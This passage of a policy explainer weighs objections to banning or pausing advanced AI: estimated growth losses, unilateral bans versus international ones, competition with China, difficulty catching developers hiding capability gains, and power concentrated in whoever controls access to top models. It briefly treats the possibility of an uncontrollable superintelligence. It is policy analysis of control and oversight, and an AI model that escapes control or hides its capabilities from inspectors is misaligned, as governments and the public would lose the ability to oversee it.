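Strict limits could delay or prevent some of AI's benefits. Sytsma's RAND model suggests that doing without autonomous agents would typically lower annual economic growth by 2.6 percentage points, not counting the effects of any delayed cures. The loss depends heavily on where the limit is. A ban on systems that outperform everyone at most tasks would not take away anything people use now. The pause that Sanders and Casar propose would affect work already under way, and could remove existing products if their definition were read broadly.

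Opponents also argue that a country that stops alone only changes who builds the system. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) reports that Trump, when asked about the dangers of AI, replied that the United States is "leading China". A British ban would have some effect on its own, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But ControlAI's bill wouldn't apply to work done entirely abroad, so the company could move its research. Both this bill and the American one would therefore commit their governments to seeking an international ban.

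The argument from competition is strongest if the winner would control what it built, because a country has good reason to fear a rival with an obedient superintelligence. If nobody can control such a system, the first country to build one gains nothing, and its rivals should want a ban as much as it does. Governments may still disagree about whether control is possible. To enforce a ban, they would also have to catch one another cheating, which is difficult if a developer can hide improvements in its software.

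The last objection is that limits concentrate power among those who keep access. Burnham told MPs that developers should concentrate powerful models "in the hands of good actors", but someone has to decide who qualifies, and at present Anthropic decides who may use Mythos. An approved bank can search its software for flaws with a better tool than a bank without access has, and a journalist investigating Anthropic would have to ask the company for access.

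This objection is much weaker against a ban on building superintelligence. ControlAI's bill would also apply to the British government, so no minister could keep a superintelligence while denying it to everyone else. Inspectors would gain considerable powers, but they wouldn't have a superintelligence to use. Keeping models inside companies concentrates power the most, because a few executives would control models that are the best researchers and hackers in the world. They could also use each model to build the next, so their advantage might keep growing.
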